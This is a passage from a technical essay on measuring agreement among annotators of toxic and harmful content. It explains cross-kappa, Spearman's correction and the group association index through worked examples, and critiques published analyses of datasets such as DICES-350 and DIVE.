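| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria, using a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The percentages and kappas imply that the less common label made up roughly a fifth of the total in all three groups, so skew can't explain the jump to 0.78. The short definition again failed to help. The people who had it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal opinions, so they were probably relying on their own views.

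The 200 posts were a hard test because Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. Agreement on an ordinary sample would probably have been higher. Both experiments are small and early, and both used tweets. They are a good reason to check the instructions before blaming the annotators, but a project can't use them to predict agreement on chatbot conversations.

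A kappa of 0.78 shows that 20 strangers could apply a rule the same way, whether or not they thought it was a good rule. Röttger and colleagues therefore interpret disagreement according to the purpose of the task. If annotators are supposed to apply a rule, disagreement means that somebody misapplied it or that the rule was inadequate, and the project team should find out which. If annotators are supposed to give opinions, Röttger and colleagues say, agreement coefficients can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well the annotators performed or how good the dataset is. Detailed rules would be a bad choice for a study of group differences, because annotators who follow them have to set aside the opinions the study is meant to compare.

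### Several causes behind one number

A low alpha may not even show how subjective the task is, because careless clicking lowers agreement on opinion questions too. Wong and colleagues list class imbalance, difficult items, unclear guidelines, unqualified annotators and ambiguity in the task among the factors that affect a single agreement figure. Researchers can't attribute a low value to one of these factors without holding the others fixed.

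Toxicity researchers often attribute low agreement to differences of perspective. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) compares several sets of labels on comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Alpha for toxicity was 0.136 among the original annotators from 2017 and between 0.20 and 0.27 in three pools from 2022 (African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators and a control group). Two small pools with experience of subjective labelling, who worked on 50 selected comments, had alphas of 0.27 and 0.40. Dutta and colleagues conclude that each annotator contributes a different perspective. That may be true, but the alphas would look the same if many annotators had been guessing on the harder comments.

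Several explanations could fit the results for threats. Among the 2017 annotators and the three 2022 pools, threats had the lowest alpha of the five categories, between 0.12 and 0.14. In the two experienced pools, alpha for threats was 0.58 and 0.63, well above their alphas for toxicity. Perhaps experience helps people recognise threats. Or threats may have been so rare in the larger datasets that skew lowered alpha, or the 50 comments may have happened to contain unusually clear ones. Experience alone can't explain agreement on toxicity, because the pool with five or more years of experience agreed less than the pool with one year. But those pools had only six and four people, so that difference may not mean much.

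A high alpha can be misleading too. A project that hired only A1 and A2 in version 1 of the 20-comment example would report perfect agreement without learning that two other people would reverse six of the labels. Krippendorff warns that agreement is deceptively high when coders are close acquaintances or discuss how to interpret the instructions. Wong and colleagues have a similar concern about crowd workers from a single region and graduate students who share an office.

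Wong and colleagues also found that agreement can depend heavily on who the annotators are. People in three cities used the same platform and form to label the same videos of facial expressions. Cohen's kappa for "contemplation" was 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur. Someone who had collected labels only in Kuala Lumpur would have had good reason to think the category was easy to label.

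Overly simple guidelines can raise alpha too. Annotators who flag every comment with a swear word and nothing else would agree almost perfectly but miss every insult that doesn't contain one. If crowd workers agree much more than trusted annotators do on the same items, Wong and colleagues suggest looking for overly simple guidelines or collusion.

### Doing without a fixed cut-off

Wong and colleagues argue that fixed cut-offs are unreasonable for subjective labels from a crowd. The cut-offs suited earlier projects, in which two graduate students followed detailed guidelines to label a balanced set of texts. Projects now hire people with very different cultures and training and ask them questions that are open to interpretation, often about rare events. Low agreement is also common outside toxicity labeling. In a study of emotions in facial expressions, more than 80% of the agreement values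 were below 0.6, and in tests of users' preferences the values are typically between 0.3 and 0.5.

These figures show that an alpha of 0.6 is hard to reach, but it may still be the right target, since a whole field could be producing unreliable labels. The effects of skew and annotator pools are a more convincing argument against a single threshold. If the same annotators can get 0.80 or 0.45 depending on the share of toxic comments in the sample, then the same threshold is strict for one project and lenient for another.

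Giving up the pass mark has drawbacks that worry Wong and colleagues. They point out that several of the most cited datasets in machine learning, including the image collection ImageNet and the reading test SQuAD, never came with chance-corrected agreement figures. Many projects instead report percent agreement, or accuracy against a consensus or a set of supposedly correct answers. Both measures tend to rise when one label dominates. Accuracy also presupposes that a correct answer exists, and even perfect annotators can't reach 100% if the reference labels contain errors. Wong and colleagues argue that people stopped using agreement coefficients because of the rigid cut-offs, which is plausible, though they offer no direct evidence for it.

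Researchers could also use subjectivity to excuse any result. Without some standard, they can publish an alpha of 0.15 and attribute it to diversity of opinion when confusing instructions and tired annotators caused it. Wong and colleagues would replace the fixed standard with a comparison against a second set of annotators, preferably trusted ones, who label some of the same items.

A project can also set a reliability standard for what it will use, whether that is a single label or an average. If each comment gets one label from someone applying a written policy, an alpha of 0.80 is still a sensible target. If the project averages several labels, that average has to be reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 for the average requires 16 labels per comment when alpha is 0.2, ten when it is 0.3 and six when it is 0.4. Comparing how two groups see a particular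 comment requires that many labels from each group, and D3 guarantees only three per region.

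## How to measure agreement between two groups: cross-replication reliability

Three labels per region are too few to show how annotators there rate a single comment, but an analyst can measure overall agreement between two groups by pooling pairs of labels from thousands of comments. Each pair must include one label from each group, because within-group alpha compares only annotators in the same group.

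Wong and colleagues proposed cross-replication reliability, or xRR, which measures only how well people in one collection of labels agree with people in another. A project labels the same items twice and changes one condition, such as the annotators' country, the instructions or the platform. The second collection replicates the first, which gives the measure its name. Their coefficient for xRR is cross-kappa. The calculation doesn't require two separate projects, so researchers also use it for groups within one dataset, with women's labels as one collection and men's as the other. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports it for demographic groups of safety annotators.

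### Calculating cross-kappa

Cross-kappa has the same form as alpha:

$$\kappa_x(X,Y) = 1 - \frac{d_o(X,Y)}{d_e(X,Y)}$$

For the observed disagreement, we pair every label an item has in collection $X$ with every label it has in collection $Y$, and average the distances:

$$\bar{D}_i = \frac{1}{RS}\sum_{r,\,s} D(x_{ri},\,y_{si}), \qquad d_o(X,Y) = \frac{\bar{D}_1 + \dots + \bar{D}_n}{n}$$

Here $\bar{D}_i$ is the average distance for item $i$, $n$ is the number of items, $R$ and $S$ are the numbers of labels per item in the two collections, and $x_{ri}$ is the label that annotator $r$ gave item $i$. The distance $D$ is 0 or 1 for categories and the squared difference for a scale, as in alpha. Two labels from the same collection never form a pair. The expected disagreement averages over every pairing of an $X$ label with a $Y$ label, whether or not they belong to the same item:

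$$d_e(X,Y) = \frac{1}{T_X T_Y}\sum_{x \in X}\,\sum_{y \in Y} D(x,\,y)$$

$T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the total numbers of labels in the two collections. Wong and colleagues warn that this sum takes a lot of computation when there are many items, but $d_e$ can be calculated without building every pair. If group A calls a share $p_A$ of comments toxic and group B a share $p_B$, then $d_e = p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$. If disagreement is measured as the squared difference between labels, $d_e$ is the sum of the two groups' variances plus the squared difference between their means.

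Each group in the example calls half the comments toxic, so $d_e$ is 0.50 in both versions. In version 1, every cross-group pair disagrees on comments 15 to 20 and agrees on the rest. That makes $d_o = 6/20 = 0.30$ and cross-kappa $1 - 0.30/0.50 = 0.40$. In version 2, every cross-group pair disagrees on comments 15 and 16, but only two of the four pairs disagree on each of comments 17 to 20, so

$$d_o = \frac{2 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.5}{20} = 0.20$$

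and cross-kappa is 0.60.

### Separate label frequencies and missing labels

Wong and colleagues extended Cohen's kappa rather than alpha because kappa allows the two groups to have different label frequencies, while alpha would pool both groups' labels to calculate the chance term. Someone who deliberately changes the annotators or the instructions should expect the label frequencies to change too. For categorical data with one label per item in each collection, cross-kappa equals Cohen's kappa. Wong and colleagues leave open whether a version based on alpha would suit other assumptions better.

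The choice between separate and pooled frequencies makes little difference. If one group calls 10% of comments toxic and another of equal size calls 30% toxic, $d_e$ is 0.34 with separate frequencies and 0.32 with pooled ones. A difference in strictness therefore still lowers cross-kappa either way. Two groups that labelled like the earlier pair of annotators, who called 14 and six of 20 comments toxic, would have a cross-kappa of only 0.31, even though the first group calls every comment toxic that the second does.

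When some labels are missing, each item still contributes the average distance among its cross-group pairs, $\bar{D}_i$, but items with more labels count for more:

$$d_o(X,Y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{R(i)+S(i)}{T_X+T_Y}\,\bar{D}_i$$

$R(i)$ and $S(i)$ are the numbers of labels on item $i$ in the two collections. The expected disagreement is an average over all pairings of existing labels. If A1 had skipped comment 15 in version 1, that comment's weight would be 3/79 instead of 4/80, the observed disagreement would fall to 0.291, and cross-kappa would rise from 0.40 to 0.42. An item that only one group labelled has no cross-group pairs. The simplest treatment is to drop it from both the observed and the expected disagreement, as Krippendorff does with items that have a single label.

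The gaps also need to be random within each group. Bechger, Hemker and Maris (2001) make this point about an older coefficient of the same kind in *About the Cluster Kappa Coefficient*. They used that coefficient in a study where two of thirty raters judged each student's performance. The first rater always knew the student and the second never did, so the groups depended on the rater's relation to the student. A toxicity project could likewise compare people whom a comment targets with people whom it doesn't.

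Cross-kappa ranges from −1 to 1, as Bechger and colleagues say. It would be −1 if group B called toxic exactly the ten comments that group A called not toxic. Wong and colleagues incorrectly give the theoretical range as 0 to 1 and say that small samples may produce slightly negative values. A clearly negative value in a large dataset would mean that the groups systematically contradict each other, not that the sample was too small.

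### Correcting for noise inside the groups

A cross-kappa of 0.60 can arise in very different situations. In version 2, people agree with members of the other group about as well as with members of their own. If each group had been unanimous, 0.60 would have meant a real division between the groups. To separate these cases, Wong and colleagues use a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* lists this correction among the origins of the theory of mental testing.

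Spearman's problem was that measurement errors weaken correlations. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes* (Csárdi, Franks and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from yeast. Biologists wanted to know how closely the amount of a protein in a cell follows the amount of messenger RNA that codes for it. Two studies of the same messenger RNAs typically correlated at only 0.62, and two studies of the same proteins at 0.57. Even if the true amounts of messenger RNA and protein were perfectly correlated, a study of one and a study of the other would correlate at about $\sqrt{0.62 \times 0.57}$, or 0.6. The observed correlations between messenger RNA and protein had a median of 0.54, so noise could account for most of the shortfall from 1.

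Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by that ceiling:

$$\rho_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_x}\,\sqrt{\text{reliability}_y}}$$

Cohen's kappa equals the ordinary correlation coefficient when two annotators give yes-or-no labels with the same frequencies. Wong and colleagues therefore put cross-kappa in place of $r_{xy}$ and the within-group agreement of each group in place of the reliabilities:

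$$\text{normalized } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\text{IRR}_X}\,\sqrt{\text{IRR}_Y}}$$

IRR stands for inter-rater reliability, here the within-group agreement. Rearranged, the formula gives an approximation for cross-kappa itself:

$$\kappa_x(X,Y) \approx \rho_{xy}\sqrt{\text{IRR}_X \times \text{IRR}_Y}$$

The true correlation $\rho_{xy}$ is the correlation the two groups' average labels would have if each average came from an unlimited number of people.

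Wong and colleagues present the approximation as an analogy, but for yes-or-no labels it follows from equations in Vanbelle and Albert (2009), in *Agreement Between Two Independent Groups of Raters*. Suppose that both groups call the same overall share $\pi$ of comments toxic. The share of people in group A who find a particular comment toxic varies from comment to comment with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, the share in group B varies with standard deviation $\sigma_B$, and the two shares have correlation $\rho$. One person from each group will then disagree with probability $2\pi(1-\pi) - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$, compared with $2\pi(1-\pi)$ by chance, so

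$$\kappa_x = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

For two people from group A, the correlation is 1 because both shares are the same, so agreement is $\sigma_A^2/\pi(1-\pi)$. Group B's agreement has the same form. The square root of the product of the two within-group values is $\sigma_A\sigma_B/\pi(1-\pi)$, and dividing the agreement between groups by it gives $\rho$.

If the groups use "toxic" at different rates, the ratio falls below $\rho$. With rates of 10% and 30%, normalized cross-kappa would be 0.81 even if the two groups' shares were perfectly correlated. A difference in strictness alone can therefore produce a value below 1.

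The approximation also shows how much within-group noise limits agreement between groups. Under Wong and colleagues' formula, the ceiling for cross-kappa is the geometric mean of the two within-group values, which is lower than the ceiling they state, the larger of the two values. If agreement is 0.05 within one group and 0.75 within the other, the geometric mean is about 0.19.

### The example again

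In version 1, both within-group alphas are 1.00, so normalizing leaves the cross-kappa at 0.40. In version 2, both alphas are 0.61, so normalizing raises the cross-kappa from 0.60 to $0.60/0.61 = 0.98$. The normalized values are much further apart than the raw ones, and they distinguish a real split from one that noise can explain.

Version 2's normalized value is slightly below 1 only because the two coefficients calculate chance disagreement differently. Alpha's chance term never pairs a label with itself, which makes $D_e$ slightly larger than 0.50 in a small sample, while cross-kappa's chance term needs no such adjustment. Wong and colleagues use Cohen's kappa within each group, which gives 0.60 here and a normalized value of exactly 1. The difference is negligible in all but small datasets.

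People often compare groups by correlating their average ratings, but unreliable averages lower this correlation. In version 2 the correlation is 0.75 only because each average comes from just two people's labels. By the Spearman–Brown formula, single labels with an agreement of 0.60 produce two-person averages with a reliability of 0.75, and dividing the correlation by this reliability gives 1 again. Wong and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison of experts and non-experts for leaving out this step. Unlike a corrected correlation, normalized cross-kappa also handles unordered categories and missing labels.

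### Facial expressions in three cities

Wong and colleagues tested the measures on their facial-expression labels from Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Toxicity labels may behave differently. For each video, annotators marked which of 30 emotions they saw, or that they were unsure. At most two people in each city labelled a given video. The dataset's roughly 4 million judgements come from 127,078 viewings, each counted as 31 judgements.

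| Emotion | Cities compared | Agreement within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

For sadness, annotators in Mexico City agreed with those in Budapest nearly as well as with each other. For contentment, though, annotators in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed fairly well within each city but not at all between the two. Kuala Lumpur seems to be the outlier, because its cross-kappa with Budapest was also about zero, while Mexico City and Budapest had a normalized value of 0.85. We can't tell from these numbers whether people in Kuala Lumpur see contentment differently or took the word on the form to mean something else.

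The awe labels have a very low cross-kappa, but agreement within each city is only slightly higher. After normalizing, Wong and colleagues consider the two cities fairly similar. That is a reasonable guess but a shaky one, because small differences in within-city agreement change the normalized value a lot. It would have been 1 if agreement within both cities had been 0.08, and 0.51 if it had been 0.16.

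Across all 31 labels, the median normalized value was 0.86 for Mexico City and Budapest, 0.74 for Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, and 0.48 for Kuala Lumpur and Budapest. Kuala Lumpur also had the highest within-city agreement on every label. This seems to reflect something about the pool as a whole, perhaps shared training or a local habit of filling in the form, because a cultural difference over particular emotions would be unlikely to produce the same pattern on every label.

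Wong and colleagues attribute the variation in within-city agreement strictly to the annotator pools, on the grounds that the samples, platform and form were the same. The platform and form were the same, but each city's annotators labelled a different subset of the dataset's 38,499 videos (22,955 in Mexico City, 27,666 in Budapest and 13,422 in Kuala Lumpur), so some of the variation could come from the videos. An analyst comparing two groups should calculate both within-group values and cross-kappa on the items that both groups labelled. Annotator pools can also differ in many ways. Average pay, for example, ranged from $12 an hour in Mexico City to $20 in Budapest, and pay may affect how carefully people work.

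### When the normalized value misleads

Seven of the 93 normalized values in the same dataset exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. Four are barely above 1. The others are 1.41 for pride between Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, and 2.15 and 2.31 for shame between Mexico City and, respectively, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Measured agreement about shame within Mexico City was only 0.02, about one-eleventh of that between Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, and dividing by the square root of such a small number inflates the normalized values.

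When a normalized value is above 1, it is better to report the raw value with an interval than to round it down to 1.0. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, a short note on Spearman's correction, advises rounding and interprets values above 1 as a sign that the errors aren't random, but random errors alone can produce them. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, simulated scores on psychological tests with purely random errors and a true correlation of 0.80. Spearman's correction gave results from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1. Rounding these down to 1.0 would hide how unstable the estimate was and leave the values that were much too low unchanged. It is also better not to normalize when within-group agreement is close to zero, and if one group's alpha is negative, the normalized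 value can't be computed.

Toxicity labels are vulnerable to this because within-group alphas of 0.15 to 0.2 are normal. The problem depends on how uncertain alpha is relative to its size, so large samples help. DICES-350 provides many pairs for the larger groups, but its small intersectional groups may well fall in the unstable range.

Wong and colleagues give no formula for an interval around cross-kappa or its normalized version. They suggest a block bootstrap, which resamples whole items with all their labels, and say that the measures' large-sample behaviour needs more study. As with alpha, resampling items leaves out the uncertainty about which people joined each group. Resampling annotators creates duplicates that agree perfectly with each other, which raises the within-group values but not cross-kappa. For the Latine annotators in DICES-350, this would by itself lower the normalized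 value by about 7%, which an analyst could mistake for a group difference.

Skewed labels also make the normalized value more sensitive. Suppose pairs of annotators within each of two groups disagree on 10 of 100 comments, and pairs across the groups disagree on either 10 or 12.

| Share of labels that are "toxic" | Within-group alpha | Normalized cross-kappa, 10 disagreements | Normalized cross-kappa, 12 disagreements |
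|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

Two more disagreements per hundred hardly matter in the balanced set, but in the skewed set they make the groups look substantially divided. Wong and colleagues argue that comparing two collections on the same items avoids the effect of skew, and it does remove the part of that effect that lowers all three coefficients together. They also say that the sensitivity to rare labels needs checking, and this calculation suggests they are right.

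Spearman's correction also assumes that errors are independent. According to *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, his formula fits simple, uncorrelated additive errors, but other kinds of error can raise an observed correlation as well as lower it. If annotators in a group discuss the hard cases and so make the same mistakes, they agree more with one another but not with outsiders, and the normalized value falls just as it would if the group had a distinctive view of toxicity. Something like this might explain part of Kuala Lumpur's results.

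Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, object that extensions of kappa such as this one are less intuitive than the originals. That criticism seems a little unfair to cross-kappa, which is ordinary chance-corrected agreement between two annotators from different groups, but fair to the normalized version. The normalized version is easier to interpret when reported with the raw cross-kappa and the two within-group values.

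### Earlier coefficients for two groups

Statisticians had the formula for cross-kappa, for complete yes-or-no labels, decades before Wong and colleagues presented it as new. In *Measuring pairwise interobserver agreement* (1982), H. J. A. Schouten looked for like-minded subgroups among observers, including seven pathologists who judged 118 slides, and derived standard errors for large samples. His coefficient for two groups averages observed and expected agreement over all pairs with one member from each, which amounts to cross-kappa. Bechger and colleagues applied it to eight referees who had judged 181 conference abstracts. They put the two strictest referees in one group and the other six in another, and found agreement of 0.25 and 0.21 within the groups and 0.17 between them. The normalized agreement between the groups is 0.73. But they had formed the groups after looking at how often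 each referee rejected abstracts, so some gap between within-group and between-group agreement was bound to appear. Anyone who sorts toxicity annotators by their labels and then compares the resulting groups will have the same problem.

Vanbelle and Albert object that Schouten's coefficient can reach 1 only if everyone in both groups agrees. They consider two groups to agree perfectly when the same share of each group chooses each label on every item, even if members disagree within each group. Their coefficient divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum the groups could reach given their internal disagreement. When 11 medical experts and 39 students answered 34 questions about unclear clinical cases, this coefficient was 0.72, while Schouten's was 0.35. Vanbelle and Albert also compared the groups' consensus answers. Agreement was 0.60 when the consensus was each group's most common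 answer, and 0.82 when at least half the group had to choose it, which left 16 of the 34 questions without a consensus. Comparisons of groups' majority labels can therefore depend on how the majority is defined. The R function *kappam_vanbelle* calculates Vanbelle and Albert's coefficient with a confidence interval.

With small groups, though, their coefficient corrects for too little of the noise. On the 20 comments, it gives 0.40 for version 1 and 0.75 for version 2, where normalized cross-kappa gives 0.98. The coefficient uses the sample's proportions as the whole group's, so a split between A1 and A2 over a comment is counted as an even division in group A. This approximation is tolerable for 39 students but poor for a dataset like D3, which has three annotators per region.

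## Comparing agreement inside and outside a group: the group association index

Cross-kappa and its normalized version compare two groups at a time, so comparing all eight regions of D3 this way takes 28 calculations. Prabhakaran and colleagues instead compare each group with everyone outside it. Their group association index (GAI) divides the agreement among a group's members by the members' agreement with outsiders:

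$$\text{GAI}_G = \frac{\text{IRR}_G}{\kappa_x(G,\ \text{everyone else})}$$

Here $\text{IRR}_G$ is Krippendorff's alpha within group $G$. The index can also use other measures of agreement, as long as the numerator and denominator are comparable. The idea comes from modularity, which network researchers use to find communities whose members have unusually many links with one another.

A GAI of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as well as they agree with each other. Four combinations of within-group and cross-group agreement are possible, illustrated here with invented values:

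| Within-group agreement | Cross-kappa | GAI | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Everyone judges the items in much the same way |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 | Nobody agrees much with anybody |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 | Members share judgements that outsiders don't |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.73 | Members agree better with outsiders than with each other |

The first two rows have the same GAI, although a project could rely on a single label in the first and not in the second. The index ignores the level of agreement, so it needs to be reported with its two components. The ceiling on cross-kappa also limits the last combination. A group with an agreement of 0.40 can reach at most $\sqrt{0.40 \times 1.00} = 0.63$ with outsiders, even if the outsiders agree perfectly with one another.

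In version 1 of the 20-comment example, each group has an alpha of 1.00 and the cross-kappa is 0.40, so GAI is 2.5 for both groups. In version 2, each group has an alpha of 0.61 and the cross-kappa is 0.60, so GAI is 1.02. The pooled alpha is 0.605 in both versions, so unlike GAI, it does not reveal the split between the groups in version 1.

### Two reasons for a high value

A GAI above 1 looks like evidence that a group has its own view of toxicity, but it can also mean that the group is more consistent than everyone else. We can see this by substituting Wong and colleagues' approximation for cross-kappa into the definition. If $A$ is the group, $R$ is everyone else and $\rho$ is the true correlation between their average labels, then

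$$\text{GAI}_A \approx \frac{\text{IRR}_A}{\rho\sqrt{\text{IRR}_A \times \text{IRR}_R}} = \frac{1}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{\text{IRR}_A}{\text{IRR}_R}}$$

This expression is derived from two published formulas and is only as accurate as the approximation. The factor $1/\rho$ is large when the group ranks the items differently from everyone else. The square root is large when the group's members agree with each other more than outsiders do. A GAI of 1.5 could come from a true correlation of 0.67 with equal agreement inside and outside the group, or from a perfect correlation with agreement inside the group 2.25 times that outside it.

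Consider 50 comments, half of them toxic, and suppose that each has a correct label. Group A's two annotators always give the correct label. Group B's two annotators see the comments the same way as group A but are careless. Each mislabels ten comments, five toxic and five not. Two of the comments are mislabeled by both, which is the average overlap if their errors are independent. They therefore disagree on 16 comments, so group B's observed disagreement is 0.32. Its expected disagreement is 0.505, and its alpha is 0.37. Each member of A disagrees with each member of B on ten comments, so cross-kappa is $1 - 0.20/0.50 = 0.60$.

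Suppose instead that group B is careful but views ten comments differently from group A. B1 and B2 both give these ten the opposite label from group A's, five of each kind.

| | Group B is careless | Group B has a different view |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement within B | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Cross-kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| GAI of A | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| GAI of B | 0.61 | 1.67 |
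| Normalized cross-kappa | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Group A's within-group agreement, cross-kappa and GAI are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them whether group A has a distinctive view or is more careful than group B. The two cases differ only in the agreement within group B, which GAI for group A doesn't use. Normalized cross-kappa does use it, and is close to 1 when the groups differ only in how careful they are.

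*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes the DIVE dataset, in which 637 people rated the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images shown with their prompts. White women have a GAI of 1.14 and Black women 1.12, so the two groups look about equally distinctive. But White women agree more than Black women do, both with each other (0.293 versus 0.259) and with people outside their group (0.258 versus 0.232).

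If we use the whole pool's agreement, 0.24, as a rough value for everyone else, the formula splits the White women's GAI into a factor of about 1.11 for consistency and 1.03 for difference. For Black women, the factors are about 1.04 and 1.07. White women seem to stand out mostly because they are consistent, and Black women more because they judge the images differently. Neither GAI was significant after a correction for multiple tests, so this is better taken as an illustration than as a finding about the two groups.

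The components of the index are easy to confuse. Rastogi and colleagues attribute the GAI of 1.12 for Black annotators of both genders to a "high XRR" and a "low IRR". But their table gives Black annotators the lowest cross-kappa of the five ethnic groups and within-group agreement slightly above that of the whole pool. XRR measures agreement, so a high value would have lowered the index.

Two other factors complicate the split between difference and consistency. A gap in strictness lowers cross-kappa, which the formula counts as a difference in view. Also, "everyone else" is seldom a single group. Suppose a pool consists of three large groups of equal size, each unanimous, and any two of them agree at 0.40. Each group's GAI is 2.5. Agreement among the people outside any one group is only 0.70, because they belong to two groups that disagree with each other. The formula treats this division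 as inconsistency, even though each group is unanimous, and splits the 2.5 into 2.09 for difference and 1.20 for consistency.

### When two groups make up the whole pool

Where a pool contains only groups A and B, each group is "everyone else" for the other, so their GAIs have the same denominator. That gives two exact results:

$$\text{GAI}_A \times \text{GAI}_B = \frac{\text{IRR}_A \times \text{IRR}_B}{\kappa_x^2} = \frac{1}{(\text{normalized } \kappa_x)^2}, \qquad \frac{\text{GAI}_A}{\text{GAI}_B} = \frac{\text{IRR}_A}{\text{IRR}_B}$$

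The product of the two groups' GAIs shows how far apart the groups are after allowing for noise, and the ratio shows which group is more consistent. In the 50-comment example, the product is 1.02 when group B is careless and 2.78 when it has a different view. If two groups differ only in consistency, their GAIs must be on opposite sides of 1 or both equal to 1. If both GAIs are clearly above 1, a difference in consistency can't be the whole explanation.

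Published figures for men and women allow a check on real labels. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the DIVE data, gives the components to four decimal places. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) reports GAI for two other sets of labels, one on the offensiveness of 2,338 YouTube comments on videos from American news channels and the other on the toxicity of 5,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan.

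| Labels | GAI, men | GAI, women | Product | Normalized cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| DIVE | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| YouTube | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 0.89 |

The last two rows are approximate. Men and women have slightly different cross-kappas there, probably because a few annotators were neither.

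In the first three rows, one gender's GAI is above 1, the other's is below 1, and the product of the two is close to 1. Men and women in these pools appear to rank the items similarly, with one gender a little more consistent than the other. Yet Pandita and colleagues mark the women's 1.13 as statistically significant. A significant GAI is evidence that the index differs from what random groups would give. A difference in consistency can cause this even when the groups hold the same views.

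The YouTube comments are the exception, because both GAIs are above 1 and men and women agreed with each other significantly less than random groups of annotators did. This looks more like a real difference, though perhaps only in how strict men and women are. Within-group agreement is below 0.18 for both genders, so the normalized value of 0.89 is also quite uncertain.

The identity doesn't extend to three or more groups, because each group then has a different set of outsiders. For a small group in a large pool, the outsiders are nearly the whole pool, so pooled alpha is a reasonable substitute for the outsiders' agreement, as in the calculation for White and Black women. Calculating the outsiders' alpha directly is safer and requires no new labels, and papers that report GAI could easily add it.

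### Values below 1

By the formula, a GAI below 1 requires only that a group's within-group agreement be sufficiently lower than everyone else's. In the careless case, for example, group B has a GAI of 0.61 without any subgroups. A value below 1 can also occur when a group has subgroups whose members agree better with outsiders than with the rest of their own group. Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret it this way, as a sign of "systematic disagreement" that the grouping doesn't capture.

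One careless annotator can noticeably lower a small group's GAI. Suppose every pair of annotators in a pool agrees equally well, except that one member of a group of nine labels at random and so agrees with nobody beyond chance. That person belongs to eight of the 36 pairs inside the group, so within-group agreement falls to 28/36, or 78%, of its usual value. Cross-kappa falls only to 8/9, or 89%, because the other eight members agree with outsiders as before. GAI is therefore 0.88. With three random labellers among the nine, it would be 0.63. In a group of 57, the number of women in DICES-350, one random labeller would lower GAI only to 0.98.

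Subgroups have a less obvious effect. Suppose all the outsiders share one view, and part of a large group A shares it too. The rest of group A has a second view, and people with different views agree at only 0.20. If everyone calls the same share of comments toxic, the components are averages over pairs of people:

| Share of group A with the second view | Within-group agreement | Cross-kappa | GAI |
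|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 40% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.52 | 1.18 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.36 | 2.07 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 5.00 |

With a 40% share, for example, two members of group A have the same view with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, and agreement is $0.52 + 0.48 \times 0.20 = 0.62$. Equal amounts of random error in everyone's labels would lower both components in the same proportion and leave GAI unchanged.

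GAI first falls as the second view spreads through the group. It reaches 1, the value that is supposed to mean no association, when exactly half of the members hold that view, and rises above 1 only when more than half do. The GAI for women could therefore be 0.9 or 1.0 even if a large minority of women object to the same comments for the same reasons. This is a good reason to look at combinations of attributes when there are enough annotators, since the second view may belong mostly to, say, older women.

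Carelessness and subgroups produce different patterns of agreement between pairs of annotators. A careless annotator agrees poorly with everyone, whereas members of a subgroup agree well with each other. In a full table like DICES-350, an analyst can calculate agreement for each pair and look for such clusters. This can't work with only two members, as in the 50-comment example, because B1's ten unusual labels could be slips or the considered opinions of a community B2 doesn't belong to. To tell which, the analyst would need more people like B1 to label the comments, or B1 to label them again.

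Chance can also push the index below 1. The lowest GAI for any combination of race and gender in DICES-350 is 0.54, for Asian women, whose within-group agreement is 0.073 and whose cross-kappa is 0.134. Within-group agreement is 0.187 for all men and 0.160 for all women, so 0.17 is a reasonable estimate of agreement among everyone except Asian women, which makes normalized cross-kappa about 1.2. In a large group, neither noise nor subgroups could raise normalized cross-kappa above 1. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that subgroups explain the low GAI, and they may be partly right, but the study included only nine Asian women, so some of the result is probably due to chance in which nine took part.

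### Small cross-kappas

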